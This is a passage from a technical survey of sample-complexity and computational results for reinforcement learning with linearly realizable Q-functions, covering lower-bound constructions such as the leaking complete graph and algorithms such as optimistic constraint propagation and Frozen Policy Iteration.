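Some papers give this bound as d and others as dH, and both are correct under their own assumptions. If the same weights apply at every step, as in the house, at most d episodes are suboptimal. If each step has its own d weights, there are dH unknown weights and at most dH suboptimal episodes. The second case is a special case of the first, because the features of each step can go in a separate block of a longer vector with dH entries.

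For nonlinear function classes, the eluder dimension replaces d. If a machine has linear dynamics, quadratic costs, four state variables and one control, its Q* at each step is a quadratic function with 15 coefficients. With H = 50, OCP then has at most 750 suboptimal episodes, even though the state space is continuous.

Wen and Van Roy also show that no algorithm can improve on the bound in the worst case. In their example, each of the first d episodes begins in a new state, where the first action leads to either good or bad rewards for the rest of the episode. A separate unknown weight determines which action is good in each state. What the agent learned in earlier episodes doesn't help it choose, so it can be wrong d times.

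### A hard problem with noise only at the end

Weisz and colleagues constructed a family of problems with an exactly linear Q*, deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state. All rewards are exact except those at the last step. The learner has a generative model and knows the features of every state in advance. Even so, it needs at least

min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H))

queries in the worst case, where Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. The number of queries is therefore exponential in d or in H, whichever gives the smaller number. The bound therefore also holds with online access.

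The construction relies on the fact that exponentially many vectors in d dimensions can be nearly perpendicular to each other, although at most d can be exactly perpendicular. For example, about e^(d/200) unit vectors can have pairwise dot products of at most 1/5 in absolute value, which is about 4 × 10¹⁵ vectors when d = 7,200.

Each action has its own vector from this collection, and one secret action, a*, is best in every state. Apart from a scale factor and one constant entry, θ* is the vector of a*. The value of a* therefore depends on the dot product of its vector with itself, which is 1, while the value of any other action depends on a dot product of at most 1/5.

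The states form a tree, and the learner's position in it is the list of actions so far:

- Taking a* gives an exact reward, after which the rest of the episode pays nothing.
- Repeating an earlier action gives no reward and also ends the useful part of the episode.
- Any other action gives no reward and leads one level further down.
- At the last step, any action other than a* or a repeated one pays 1 with a tiny probability of at most q, and otherwise 0.

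With dot products of up to 1/5, the maximum reward for a* halves at each step, from about 0.53 at the first step to the order of 2^(−H) at the last. At the start, Q* is about 0.53 for a* and between 0.13 and 0.27 for every other action, because an agent that begins with a different action can still take a* at the second step. Choosing another action first therefore reduces the expected total reward by at least 0.25. The random rewards at the end are there only to keep Q* exactly linear at that point, and their probability q is 1/(3 · 2^H).

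The features must not depend on which action is the best one, a*, so Weisz and colleagues scale each action's features as if that action were a*. The learner can therefore find a* only by trying it or by seeing rewards at the last step.

To show that neither is likely, the proof compares the problem with one in which no action is special and every reward is 0. If a learner makes n queries there, with n at most a quarter of the number of actions, at least one action has probability at most 1/4 of being tried. Let a* be that action. The chance that n last-step queries all return 0 is at least (1 − q)ⁿ, which is above 3/4 when n is less than about 1/(3.5q). When n is within both limits, the probability is above 9/16 that the learner has neither tried a* nor seen anything that distinguishes it from other actions.

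With H = 50 and d = 7,200, the proof implies that a learner needs at least 2.7 × 10¹⁴ queries on average to come within 0.07 of the optimum. Replacing each random final reward with its average would leave Q* unchanged, and OCP would then have at most 7,200 suboptimal episodes.

### Reading a number and flipping a coin

The averages at the last step are very small. If H = 18, q is close to 2^(−20), or about one in a million. With exact rewards, one query returns a number such as 0.0000004, which gives the learner one linear equation for θ*. The equation is just as useful as it would be with a large number, and d independent equations determine all the weights.

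With random payouts, the same query nearly always returns 0. If the probability of a payout is 2^(−20), there is a 91% chance that 100,000 queries all return 0. The learner needs about a million queries to see a single payout, and about 100 million to estimate the probability to within 10% of its value, which gives it only one rough equation.

The lower bound has a factor of 1/q instead of the 1/ε² that coin flips usually require, because a coin that almost always lands the same way has low variance. If the payouts were as noisy as a fair coin, reducing the error to 2^(−20) would take on the order of 2⁴⁰ samples, or about a trillion.

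Weisz and colleagues analyze least-squares value iteration, which fits the weights one step at a time, starting from the last. At each step, the learner averages samples at a few well-chosen state-action pairs, fits the weights to these averages, and uses the fitted values to estimate future rewards when it fits the step before. In the paper's error bound, each step multiplies the error by about 2 + √(2d). For d = 10, the factor is about 6.5 per step and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ over 20 steps. To compensate, the learner needs on the order of H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a fully deterministic MDP, the error at the last step is zero, so it remains zero at every earlier step.

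These are worst-case results, and a little noise doesn't necessarily make OCP fail in practice. Wen and Van Roy tested it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the agent keeps upright by pushing a cart with a force of −50, 0 or 50 newtons. The features sorted the states and actions into 2,886 groups. One version of the test added a random disturbance of up to 2.5 newtons to every push. Over 1,000 episodes, least-squares value iteration with ε-greedy exploration kept the pole up for less than 7.2 seconds on average, with or without the disturbance. OCP did orders of magnitude better in both versions, though somewhat worse with the disturbance than without it. When two constraints conflict, OCP keeps the one with the lower upper bound and ignores the other, so a false constraint does not leave it without candidates. The noise was also small compared with the forces that mattered, whereas in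 the hard problem it completely hides the payouts.

### Fewer actions

The construction needs exponentially many actions, but their number alone can't explain the result, because noisy rewards are manageable with any number of actions when H = 1. Weisz and colleagues point out that the same is true of longer episodes if every policy's Q-function is linear.

*TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) then proved an exponential lower bound with far fewer actions. With at least m actions, where m is the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, a learner may need 2^Ω(m) queries. The setting again has deterministic transitions, noisy rewards and a generative model.

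The secret is now a string of about m plus and minus signs. During an episode, the agent assembles about H/m guesses in sequence. If a guess matches the secret in more than three quarters of its signs, the agent receives the highest reward still available and the episode is effectively over. Otherwise, the available reward shrinks, and the next guess must differ from the last in at least a quarter of its signs. An agent that runs out of guesses receives a Bernoulli reward with an exponentially small success probability. Q* is a fourth-degree polynomial in the secret's signs, which makes it linear in about m⁴ products of those signs, so m can't exceed d^(1/4).

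This version matters mainly for very large problems. With d = 7,200 and H = 50, m is about 7, and 2⁷ is only 128. Reaching m = 100 requires H = 10,000 and d = 100 million.

The number of actions matters when rewards are noisy. If it is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, the TensorPlan algorithm finds a near-optimal policy with a number of queries polynomial in (dH/ε)^A. With d = 20, H = 50 and ε = 0.05, this expression is 4 × 10⁸ for two actions and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ for four. The lower bound implies that an agent cannot, in general, replace a choice among 1,024 actions with ten choices between two, because the intermediate states would need features of their own that keep Q* linear. Weisz and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of actions is enough when the transitions are also random.

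The table gives the results for a linear Q* and deterministic transitions, with one set of weights for all steps.

| Rewards | Number of actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| exact | any | at most d suboptimal episodes |
| noisy | fixed | polynomial in d, H and 1/ε |
| noisy | at least min(d^(1/4), √H) | at least 2^Ω(min(d^(1/4), √H)) queries |
| noisy | exponential in min(d, H) | at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries |

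Under the stronger assumption that both V* and Q* are linear in every state, a polynomial number of episodes is enough for any number of actions. The assumption must hold even in states that the agent can never reach. If the functions are linear only in the reachable states, the exponential lower bound applies again. Weisz and colleagues show that the difference comes from not knowing which states are reachable. A learner that knew this could delete the unreachable states, and a polynomial number of episodes would then be enough.

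### Features that are slightly wrong

OCP treats even tiny numbers as exact, so it depends on exact features as much as on exact rewards. In practice, Q* is at best close to a linear function of the features. Suppose total rewards are at most 1, and let ξ be the largest error of the best linear fit. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that if ξ is of order √(H/d), finding a near-optimal policy can take on the order of 2^H episodes. This holds even in a fully deterministic MDP whose transitions the agent knows.

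In a binary tree with a single rewarded path, features can approximate Q* closely without helping to find the reward. At each step, Q* is 1 for the state-action pair on the path and 0 for all others. Each pair at that step gets its own unit feature vector, nearly perpendicular to the rest, and the weight vector is the feature vector of the pair on the path. The fitted value is then 1 for that pair and at most ξ in absolute value for the others. The same features work for every possible path, so they contain no information about where the reward is.

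For H = 50 and ξ = 0.1, about 28,000 features per step are enough for this. If the fit were exact, OCP would have at most 28,000 × 50 = 1.4 million suboptimal episodes. With errors of 0.1, the agent has to try paths blindly, which takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes. (Features that could represent every possible path exactly would need 2⁵⁰ dimensions at the last step.)

The agent faces this problem even if it knows the tree's full structure, because it doesn't know the rewards. Du and colleagues also rule out ordinary curve fitting as the cause, since a polynomial number of samples from the right states would be enough to fit the values, but the agent doesn't know which states those are. The lower bound is still exponential if the optimal policy, instead of Q*, is a linear function of the features, even when that function is exact and separates the best action from the others by a clear margin.

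Du and colleagues' 2020 work on agnostic Q-learning shows how accurate the features have to be. They prove that an agent in a fully deterministic MDP can find an exactly optimal policy in about d episodes, up to a logarithmic factor, if ξ is at most of order gap/√d, where gap is the smallest suboptimality gap in any state.

Their algorithm is recursive. When the agent reaches a state, it checks whether its records cover each action's features well enough to predict the action's value by least squares. If they don't, it takes the action, applies the same procedure to the next state to find that state's optimal value, adds the reward and records the total. Once it has a value for every action, it takes the action with the highest value and plays on to the end of the episode. It then uses the total reward it collected, rather than its prediction, as the value of the state.

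This last step prevents errors from building up. A prediction only has to be accurate to within half the gap to identify the best action. Because nothing is random, playing that action then reveals the exact value, so the calculation for the previous time step starts from data without errors. Least-squares value iteration instead uses the fitted values themselves in the next calculation.

This requires high accuracy. With the published constants and a gap of 0.5, the algorithm can tolerate errors of up to about 0.0035 when d = 100 and about 0.00036 when d = 10,000. No polynomial algorithm can tolerate much larger errors in general. Du and colleagues adapt the 2019 lower bound to show that even with a gap of 1, errors of order C/√d can force the agent to play on the order of 2^C episodes.

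The algorithm also works with noisy rewards if the agent averages repeated samples. The number of episodes is then polynomial in d and H and grows with log(1/δ)/gap². This is consistent with the exponential lower bound because the gaps in the hard problem shrink to about 2^(−H) at the last step, so 1/gap² is exponential too.

Wen and Van Roy prove a stronger guarantee for features that only sort the combinations of state, action and step into G groups. OCP then falls short of the optimum by more than 2ξH(H + 1) in at most G episodes, whatever the gap. For H = 10 and ξ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.22. It grows with H² but not with the number of features.

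### Exploring before the reward is known

In reward-free reinforcement learning, an agent first explores for a number of episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to compute a near-optimal policy using only the data it has collected. This is useful when several tasks share the same environment. In the tabular setting, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in S, A and H.

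*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proves that with a linear Q*, an agent that explores without observing rewards can need exponentially many samples, even if the MDP is deterministic and the features are exact. Optimistic constraint propagation (OCP) can't help in this setting, because every equation it uses includes an observed reward.

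The problem becomes manageable when the features also describe the transitions. In a linear MDP, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of the features. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for this case needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. During exploration, the agent rewards itself for visiting state-action pairs whose features its data cover poorly.

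With a generative model, the learner also avoids needing exponentially many samples in deterministic systems. For each step, it can pick up to d pairs whose features span all the others and query each pair once to find its next state. Once the learner is given the reward function, it works backwards. At the last step, Q* equals the reward, which gives the weights for that step. One step earlier, the Q-value of each chosen pair is its reward plus the best value in the next state, which the learner can now calculate, and these Q-values give the weights for that step. This takes at most dH queries. With online access, the agent may need pairs in parts of the state space that it has never reached.

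## Linear value functions with a clear best action: random transitions

In the hard problem that Weisz and colleagues built in 2020, the secret action is far better than the others at first, but its advantage shrinks to about 2^(−H) by the last step. Few practical tasks depend on differences that small. Suppose instead that the best action is better than the next best by at least a constant, such as 0.1, in every state and at every step. An agent can then act optimally using estimates of Q* that are off by less than half this gap.

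A constant gap is enough to avoid exponential sample complexity when the transitions are deterministic and the start state is fixed, but not when the transitions are random and the agent can only play episodes from the start state.

### Noisy rewards with deterministic transitions

In the recursive algorithm that Du and colleagues published in 2020, the agent predicts an action's value from its records if they cover the action's features well enough, and explores the action otherwise. To decide which, it keeps the matrix

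C = (gap²/16) · I + Σ φφᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the features φ of all recorded state-action pairs. The uncertainty of a new pair is φᵀC⁻¹φ, which is small if the records already include similar features. The agent predicts if the uncertainty is at most 1.

Each exploration at least doubles the determinant of C. Features have length at most 1, which limits the determinant's growth, so after T explorations 2^T can be at most (1 + 16T/(d · gap²))^d. With d = 100 and a gap of 0.1, this allows at most about 1,450 explorations, however many states there are.

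If the rewards are noisy, the agent averages repeated samples until each average is within η/H of the true mean, for some small η. The value it records for a pair is a sum of at most H such averages, so it is off by at most η. Predictions magnify this error by a factor of order √d, so they still rank the best action first if η is a small enough multiple of gap/√d. As with exact rewards, the agent records the rewards that follow rather than its predictions, so the magnified error never enters its records.

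The sample complexity is polynomial but can still be large. For an eluder dimension of 10, H = 10, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1.7 million samples of each reward the agent uses.

The method also depends on returning to the same state many times, and replaying earlier actions no longer guarantees this when transitions are random. Each action could also lead to many next states, each needing its own recursion.

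### The leaking complete graph

In 2019, Du and colleagues listed the case of a linear Q*, a gap, random transitions and online access as an open problem. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that learning in this case can take exponentially many samples, using an example they call a leaking complete graph.

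It has m numbered states, m actions with the same numbers, and an absorbing state f, which the agent can never leave. Each number i has a unit vector v(i), and the dot product of any two of these vectors is between −1/6 and 1/6. One number, a*, is the secret best action. An episode begins in a random numbered state. Before the last step, an agent in state i has these options:

- **Another ordinary action j.** The agent moves to state j with probability p = v(i)·v(j) + 1/3 and otherwise falls into f. Its reward is −p/3.
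- **The secret action a\*.** If i is not itself a*, the agent receives v(i)·v(a*) + 1/3 and goes to f.
- **The state's own number i.** The agent receives 1/8 and goes to f.

In f, one action gives a reward of 0 and all others give −1. The graph is "complete" because nearly every numbered state can lead to every other, and it "leaks" because the agent often moves to f. The survival probability p is at least 1/6 and at most 1/2.

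The penalty of p/3 makes Q* linear. An agent that reaches state j can take a* next, so V*(j) is v(j)·v(a*) + 1/3. The value of action j is therefore −p/3 + p · (v(j)·v(a*) + 1/3), which simplifies to p · (v(j)·v(a*)). If the features are p · v(j), the unknown weights are v(a*). One extra feature accounts for f and for a state's own number.

For example, suppose v(4)·v(7) = 0.1 and v(7)·v(a*) = −0.05. An agent that takes action 7 in state 4 gets a reward of −0.144 and has a 0.433 probability of surviving to reach state 7. State 7 has value 0.283, so the action has value 0.433 × 0.283 − 0.144 = −0.022, which matches 0.433 × (−0.05). At the last step there is no next state, so the reward equals Q*.

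In every numbered state other than a*, the secret action is worth at least 1/6 and any other action at most 1/8, so the gap is at least 1/24, even at the last step. In state a*, the best action is worth 1/8 and the next best at most 1/12, so the gap is again at least 1/24. According to Weisz and colleagues, this construction differs from their 2020 one in that the values stay large throughout the episode and the probability of reaching the later steps shrinks instead.

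### What the agent can find out

The features are the same for every possible a*, and so are the transitions and rewards of the ordinary actions before the last step. So the agent can learn about a* only by happening to take it or by still being in a numbered state at the last step. In the second case, the exact reward p · (v(j)·v(a*)) gives one linear equation for v(a*), and d independent equations would determine v(a*), just as in OCP.

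To show that both are unlikely, Wang and colleagues compare the problem with one that has no secret action. An agent takes at most KH actions in K episodes there, so at least one of the m candidates for a* has a probability of at most KH/m of being among them. The agent must survive H − 1 transitions to act in a numbered state at the last step. For at least one choice of a*, the probability that K episodes produce any information is then at most

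KH/m + K/2^(H−1).

By the theorem, there is a constant c > 0 such that any algorithm with online access needs at least 2^(c·min(d,H)) samples in the worst case to have more than a 10% chance of finding a policy within 0.05 of the optimum. An agent that doesn't know a* can get little more than the 1/8 it collects by taking the state's own number, while the optimum is about 1/3 if the dot products average out to zero.

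All the rewards are exact, so the difficulty comes from the random transitions alone. The random start isn't essential, because Wang and colleagues also give a version with a fixed starting state. In that version, choosing a* brings the agent back to the start, and choosing any other number leads with certainty to the state with that number. An agent that knew a* could reach every numbered state at any later step with probability 1. The result therefore doesn't depend on states that no policy can reach reliably.

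### The numbers for 40 steps

With H = 40, the agent has to survive 39 transitions, which happens in at most one episode in 2³⁹, or about 1 in 550 billion. The written proof gives a weaker bound of about 1 in 75,000. The conference version by Wang and colleagues has survival probabilities of up to 3/4 per transition, and the proof in the later version still uses 3/4 as an upper limit.

The dimension d matters because it determines the number of actions, m. The construction needs m nearly perpendicular vectors in about d dimensions, so it uses m = exp(d/288), rounded down. An agent can always try the actions one after another, which takes about m episodes.

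| Feature dimension d | Actions m |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 |
| 4,000 | 1.1 million |
| 8,000 | 1.2 trillion |

With d = 1,000 features, the agent finds the secret action a* in about 32 episodes, whatever the horizon. d must reach about 7,800 before trying every action takes as long as waiting to survive 39 transitions. With d = 8,000 and H = 40, an agent has at most a 4% chance of learning anything about a* in a billion episodes, by the formula above.

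The compact form of the theorem hides this difference between d and H because it uses the same constant c for both. Since exp(d/288) is about 2^(d/200), c can be at most about 1/200. For H = 40, the bound would then be 2^0.2, or about 1.15 samples.

### Sampling from a chosen state

A learner with a generative model can solve the leaking graph easily by querying rewards directly at the last step, where at most d well-chosen queries determine v(a*).

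The 2019 paper by Du and colleagues has a method for any problem with a linear Q* and a gap:

1. For each step, the learner picks up to d state-action pairs whose features can be combined, with coefficients between −1 and 1, into the features of every other pair.
2. Beginning with the last step, it samples each chosen pair many times, follows the policy it has already learned for the later steps, and averages the total rewards.
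3. It uses these averages to predict all other Q-values at that step, and picks the action with the highest value in each state.

If every average is within gap/(2d) of the truth, every prediction is within gap/2, so the learner picks an optimal action everywhere. The totals it then collects for the previous step come from an exactly optimal policy, so no error carries over. For d = 10, H = 40, a gap of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and total rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound for averages shows that about 190,000 plays of each of 400 pairs is enough.

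Learning with a generative model therefore takes exponentially fewer samples than learning online in this setting. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the tabular setting, where the best known rates for the two kinds of access are nearly the same. The only earlier exponential separation they knew of was for reward-free exploration.

Much weaker access is also enough. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent return to states it has visited in the current episode and continue from there. In the leaking graph, an agent that falls into f could go back one step and try again. Each transition succeeds with probability at least 1/6, so each step takes at most six tries on average, and reaching the last step takes at most 234 on average. The agent can then return to the last state repeatedly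 to test up to d different actions.

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in d, H and 1/gap for every problem with a linear Q*, regardless of the number of states and actions. The agent explores optimistically and uses the gap, which it must know, to decide when to return to an earlier state. Being able to return also helps explain why the deterministic case is easy, since the agent can reach an earlier state again there by replaying the same actions.

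*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) extends the idea to nonlinear functions and doesn't require the best action to be better than the others by a clear gap. To test a candidate Q-function, a learner must compare the function's value for an action with the reward plus the average of the function's values over the next states. One observed next state gives only a noisy estimate of this average, and squaring the difference adds the noise to the apparent error. If the learner can return to the state, it can repeat the action and estimate the average accurately.

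Their guarantee requires low coverability, meaning that a single distribution over states and actions comes close to covering whatever any policy visits. The leaking graph doesn't meet this requirement because its coverability is at least m. Mhammedi and colleagues also point to Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to earlier states during training. On Montezuma's Revenge, it beat the best agents trained with online access by a wide margin.

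### Conditions that limit rare mistakes

Online access can be enough if the transitions satisfy a further condition. Wang and colleagues give two such conditions, and both limit the influence of rare events.

The algorithm fits the weights for each step by regression. The agent takes an action, follows its current policy to the end of the episode, and uses the total reward as an estimate of Q*. Because of the gap, small errors in the weights rarely lead to a wrong action. But when the policy chooses a wrong action, the total reward is lower than Q*, which distorts the weights for the step before.

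The size of the distortion depends on the average squared shortfall. Suppose each mistake causes a shortfall of 1 and mistakes occur in one episode in a million, so the average squared shortfall is also one in a million. If regression turns this average into a mistake rate 10,000 times as large at the previous step, the rate there is 1%. One step before that, the bound on the rate exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

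The low-variance condition prevents this growth. For every policy π and every step, it requires

average of (V* − V^π)² ≤ C_var · (average of V* − V^π)²,

where the averages are over the states that π visits at that step. If C_var is 1, an average shortfall of one in a million has an average square of only one in a trillion. After multiplication by 10,000, the mistake rate is one in 100 million, so it falls from step to step.

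If the transitions are deterministic and the start state is fixed, a deterministic policy visits a single state at each step, so C_var = 1 is enough for it. In the leaking graph, C_var must be at least 550 billion for a policy that keeps moving between numbered states and acts correctly in f. At step 40, this policy is nearly always in f, where it has no shortfall. It is in a numbered state at most once in 550 billion episodes, and its shortfall there is at least 1/24.

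The other condition, hypercontractivity, restricts the features. For every policy, step and fixed list of weights w, the average of (φ·w)⁴ must be at most C_hyper times the square of the average of (φ·w)². For Gaussian features with mean zero, C_hyper is 3. For a feature that is 1 in a fraction q of episodes and 0 otherwise, C_hyper must be at least 1/q. A small C_hyper means that no tiny group of episodes contains most of the information about any weight, so mistakes in a few episodes can't distort the fit much. The leaking graph violates this condition too, because its informative features almost never appear at late steps.

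Under either condition, the number of episodes doesn't depend on the number of actions and is polynomial in 1/ε, provided that ε is small enough compared with the gap, 1/d, 1/H and the inverse of the constant. In each state, the agent samples actions whose features represent those of all the others well, instead of trying every action equally often as in an earlier version of the algorithm. It also checks whether its current policy leads to features that its data cover poorly. If so, it collects data there and refits the weights.

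These conditions are hard to check in practice because they must hold for every policy, including very bad ones. Wang and colleagues list finding more natural conditions as an open problem.

### Does the example need so many actions?

One objection is that no real task has a trillion unrelated actions. With 20 actions, an agent would solve the leaking graph in about 20 episodes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out an algorithm whose sample complexity is polynomial in A, d and H.

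The objection is right about this graph, but having many actions isn't enough to make a problem hard. The same graph, with the same actions, becomes easy if the agent can reload an earlier state. Large action sets also arise naturally when an action combines several choices. For example, ten settings with four options each give about a million actions, too many for an agent to try, which is why features are useful.

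Weisz and colleagues showed in 2021 that far fewer actions are enough for an exponential lower bound in problems without a gap. They expected a similar change to their construction to produce a constant gap under online access, but did not prove it. It is therefore unsettled whether random transitions make a linear Q* with a gap exponentially hard to learn when there are only a few actions.

The table below collects the results for an exactly linear Q*. "Few" means a fixed number of actions that doesn't grow with d or H. With deterministic transitions and noisy rewards, the polynomial results for online access also assume a fixed start.

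Without a gap, random transitions with exact rewards are exponentially hard even with a generative model, because a random transition can simulate a noisy reward. Instead of giving a reward of 1 with probability q, the last action can lead with probability q to an extra state whose reward is always 1, and otherwise to one whose reward is always 0. One more step and one more feature are enough to keep Q* linear.

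| Gap | Transitions | Rewards | Online access | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | deterministic | exact | polynomial | polynomial |
| none | deterministic | noisy | exponential (few actions: polynomial) | exponential (few actions: polynomial) |
| none | random | exact | exponential (few actions: unsettled) | exponential (few actions: unsettled) |
| none | random | noisy | exponential (few actions: unsettled) | exponential (few actions: unsettled) |
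| constant | deterministic | exact | polynomial | polynomial |
| constant | deterministic | noisy | polynomial | polynomial |
| constant | random | exact | exponential (few actions: unsettled) | polynomial |
| constant | random | noisy | exponential (few actions: unsettled) | polynomial |

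## Computing time under stronger linear assumptions

The results so far consider only how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. An agent might need only a few thousand episodes but an infeasible amount of computation to decide how to play the next one.

Under either of two assumptions stronger than a linear Q*, a polynomial number of episodes is enough even if transitions are random, without requiring a gap or a generative model. However, the general algorithms that achieve this take too long to run in practice. If transitions are deterministic, an agent can also run in polynomial time, even with random rewards and random starting states.

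### Two ways to strengthen a linear Q*

Linear realizability for all policies means that every policy π has its own list of weights θ^π with Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ^π. Linear Bellman completeness is a condition on the Bellman equation instead. Pick any weights θ for the next step, even absurd ones, and treat φ · θ as the Q-values there. There must then be weights θ′ for the current step such that

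φ(s, a) · θ′ = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max φ(s′, a′) · θ

for every state and action, where the maximum runs over the actions a′. Expected rewards must be linear in the features too. Under both assumptions, each step of the episode may have its own weights.

Either assumption makes Q* linear, but neither implies the other. Suppose that both colored rooms in the three-room house give a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and that the hall, the red room and the blue room each have their own feature. Setting all three weights to 1 then gives the Q-function of every policy. But if we set the weight to 1 for red and 0 for blue, the hall's left door is worth 1 and its right door 0, although both doors have the same features. No θ′ can reproduce these two values, so Bellman completeness fails. Ke and colleagues give a similar example.

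For the reverse case, suppose that in both colored rooms going left gives reward 1 and going right gives reward 0. There is one feature for the hall, shared by both its doors, one for going left in a colored room, and one for going right. For any weights, the best value is the same in both rooms, so completeness holds. But under a policy that goes left in the red room and right in the blue room, the hall's left door has value 1 and its right door has value 0, and again no weight fits both.

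In the all-ones house, merging the red and blue features into one would restore completeness. Adding a feature can therefore break completeness, although it never breaks realizability. Ke and colleagues consider this sensitivity to extra features a major drawback, since designers of large neural networks can't choose features that carefully. However, completeness does hold in linear MDPs and in the standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

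Mhammedi and colleagues describe two obvious ways to explore that are difficult to use under completeness when transitions are random. The agent can keep the set of all weights that fit its data and search for the most optimistic policy, but no known method solves this nonconvex optimization problem efficiently. Or it can add a bonus to the value of poorly explored features, as algorithms for linear MDPs do, but the usual bonuses are quadratic in the features, and completeness only guarantees that linear functions stay linear.

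### Noise only where there are no data

*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the fitted weights, so that the agent sometimes overestimates an unfamiliar action and tries it. The noise has to be larger than the estimation error, and under completeness both can grow exponentially in H, in the same way as the weight vector. Suppose 100 rooms all lead to one final room that has reward 1, and each room has its own feature. The final room's value needs a single weight of 1, but the values one step earlier need 100 such weights, so the length of the weight vector grows from 1 to 10. In other problems, one step can multiply the length by any factor.

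Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step and fits weights to the values it currently assigns to the next states in its records. Because transitions are deterministic, each recorded action always leads to the same next state, so these values contain no sampling error. Completeness guarantees that some weights match all of them exactly. The fit is therefore exact for every feature vector in the span of the recorded ones, so the agent adds noise to the weights only in directions perpendicular to that span.

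The noise is still exponentially large, but it affects few episodes. If an episode stays within the span of the records at every step, the noise doesn't affect the predicted values along its path. Otherwise, the episode adds a new dimension to the records of at least one step, which can happen at most dH times. Each of these episodes loses at most H if rewards are at most 1 per step. With known rewards, the regret is therefore of order dH² up to logarithmic factors, or 1,000 for d = H = 10. If the rewards are random and unknown, the agent estimates them separately, and the regret rises to order d^2.5·H^2.5 + d²H^1.5·√K. Finding a policy within ε of optimal then takes on the order of d⁴H³/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of actions.

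Fitting the weights is difficult because they must keep the predicted values below a limit in every state, including states the agent has never seen. To check this, Wu and colleagues assume an optimization oracle, a subroutine that finds the state and action with the highest value of φ · θ among all states and actions. If the states are camera images, the oracle has to search all possible images. Even with the oracle, their method takes on the order of d⁷ operations and d oracle calls, up to logarithmic factors, to fit the value weights for one step. For d = 100, that is about 10¹⁴ operations, and the agent repeats the fit for every step of every episode.

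### A policy cover, built one step at a time

Mhammedi and colleagues do without this oracle. Their agent needs only to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by checking each one if there are finitely many. It begins by building a policy cover, a small set of policies for each step whose features span nearly everything that any policy can reach. At step h, it keeps the subspace of feature directions found so far and repeats the following procedure:

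1. It picks a direction perpendicular to the subspace and invents a reward, paid only at step h, equal to the component of the features in that direction. It also tries the negative of this reward.
2. It computes the best policy for each invented reward, using data from the policies that cover the earlier steps.
3. It plays test episodes and counts how often the features at step h fall outside the subspace.
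4. If they do so often enough, it keeps the policy and adds a direction to the subspace. If no perpendicular direction yields such a policy, it moves on to step h + 1.

The subspace can grow at most d times per step. The invented rewards are exact, so with deterministic transitions the fits in the second item are exact too, and ordinary least squares is enough. The resulting policy is optimal from nearly every starting state, not only on average. If these policies rarely leave the subspace, no other policy leaves it often.

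Random starts complicate the argument because each start can produce different features. The proof uses the fact that, among n + 1 independent draws of a vector in d dimensions, the last lies outside the span of the others with probability at most d/(n + 1). This is because at most d of the vectors can lie outside the span of the rest, and each draw is equally likely to be one of them. For d = 10 and n = 999, the probability is at most 1%.

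To learn the real rewards, the agent plays another set of d policies for each step, chosen so that any policy's average features are approximately a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −2 and 2. It estimates the reward weights from these episodes and plans as if the estimates were exact. This avoids a regression on noisy total rewards, which would require a bound on the weights of the Q-functions. The reward weights, by contrast, are bounded by assumption.

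Running time and sample complexity are both polynomial, but with the published parameter settings, testing a single candidate policy takes on the order of d⁶H⁶/ε² episodes. The oracle-based algorithm by Wu and colleagues has a much smaller bound on the number of episodes for the whole learning process.

### Freezing the policy

Ke and colleagues assume linear realizability for all policies, which suggests a different method, policy iteration. The agent estimates the Q-function of its current policy from the total rewards it collects, switches to the actions with the highest estimates, and repeats. But after each switch, the totals it has already collected still reflect the old policy. With a simulator, the agent could return to the same states and collect new totals, but with random starts and online access it usually can't.

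Their algorithm, Frozen Policy Iteration, keeps old records valid. The agent considers an action covered if its records include enough similar features, judged by the same kind of uncertainty measure that Du and colleagues' recursive algorithm uses. If some action in a state is not covered, the agent takes it. Once every action in a state is covered, the agent chooses the best one according to estimates from its records at that point, and never changes that choice.

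After each episode, the agent finds the last uncovered action it took and records only that action and the total reward from that step on. Later actions in the episode were already frozen and the transitions are deterministic, so any future policy would follow the same path from that point. The recorded total therefore remains a fair sample of the current policy's Q-value.

An agent that has covered every action in the starting state may still be unsure what to do in some later state s, but that choice matters little. No recorded path runs through s, since the action there would otherwise be frozen, so changing that action doesn't change any recorded Q-value. By linearity, the Q-value of a covered starting action is close to a combination of the recorded ones, so it can't change much either. An episode is therefore near-optimal unless its starting state has an uncovered action, in which case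 it adds a record. Only a limited number of records can be added before every action is covered, so at most order d²H⁴/ε² episodes fall short of optimal by more than ε.

A second version works at several levels of accuracy and has regret of order √(d²H⁶K), which is optimal in d and K when H = 1. Its running time grows with HK²A times a polynomial in d. In small experiments on two balancing tasks, CartPole and an inverted pendulum, Ke and colleagues found that the algorithm learned better with freezing than without it.

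The table compares the guarantees for deterministic transitions with random rewards and starting states, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The example uses d = H = 10, rewards of up to 1 per step and ε = 0.5, which is 5% of the largest possible total reward. The entry for Ke and colleagues counts only poor episodes.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Episodes | Example | Search the agent must be able to do |
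|---|---|---|---|---|
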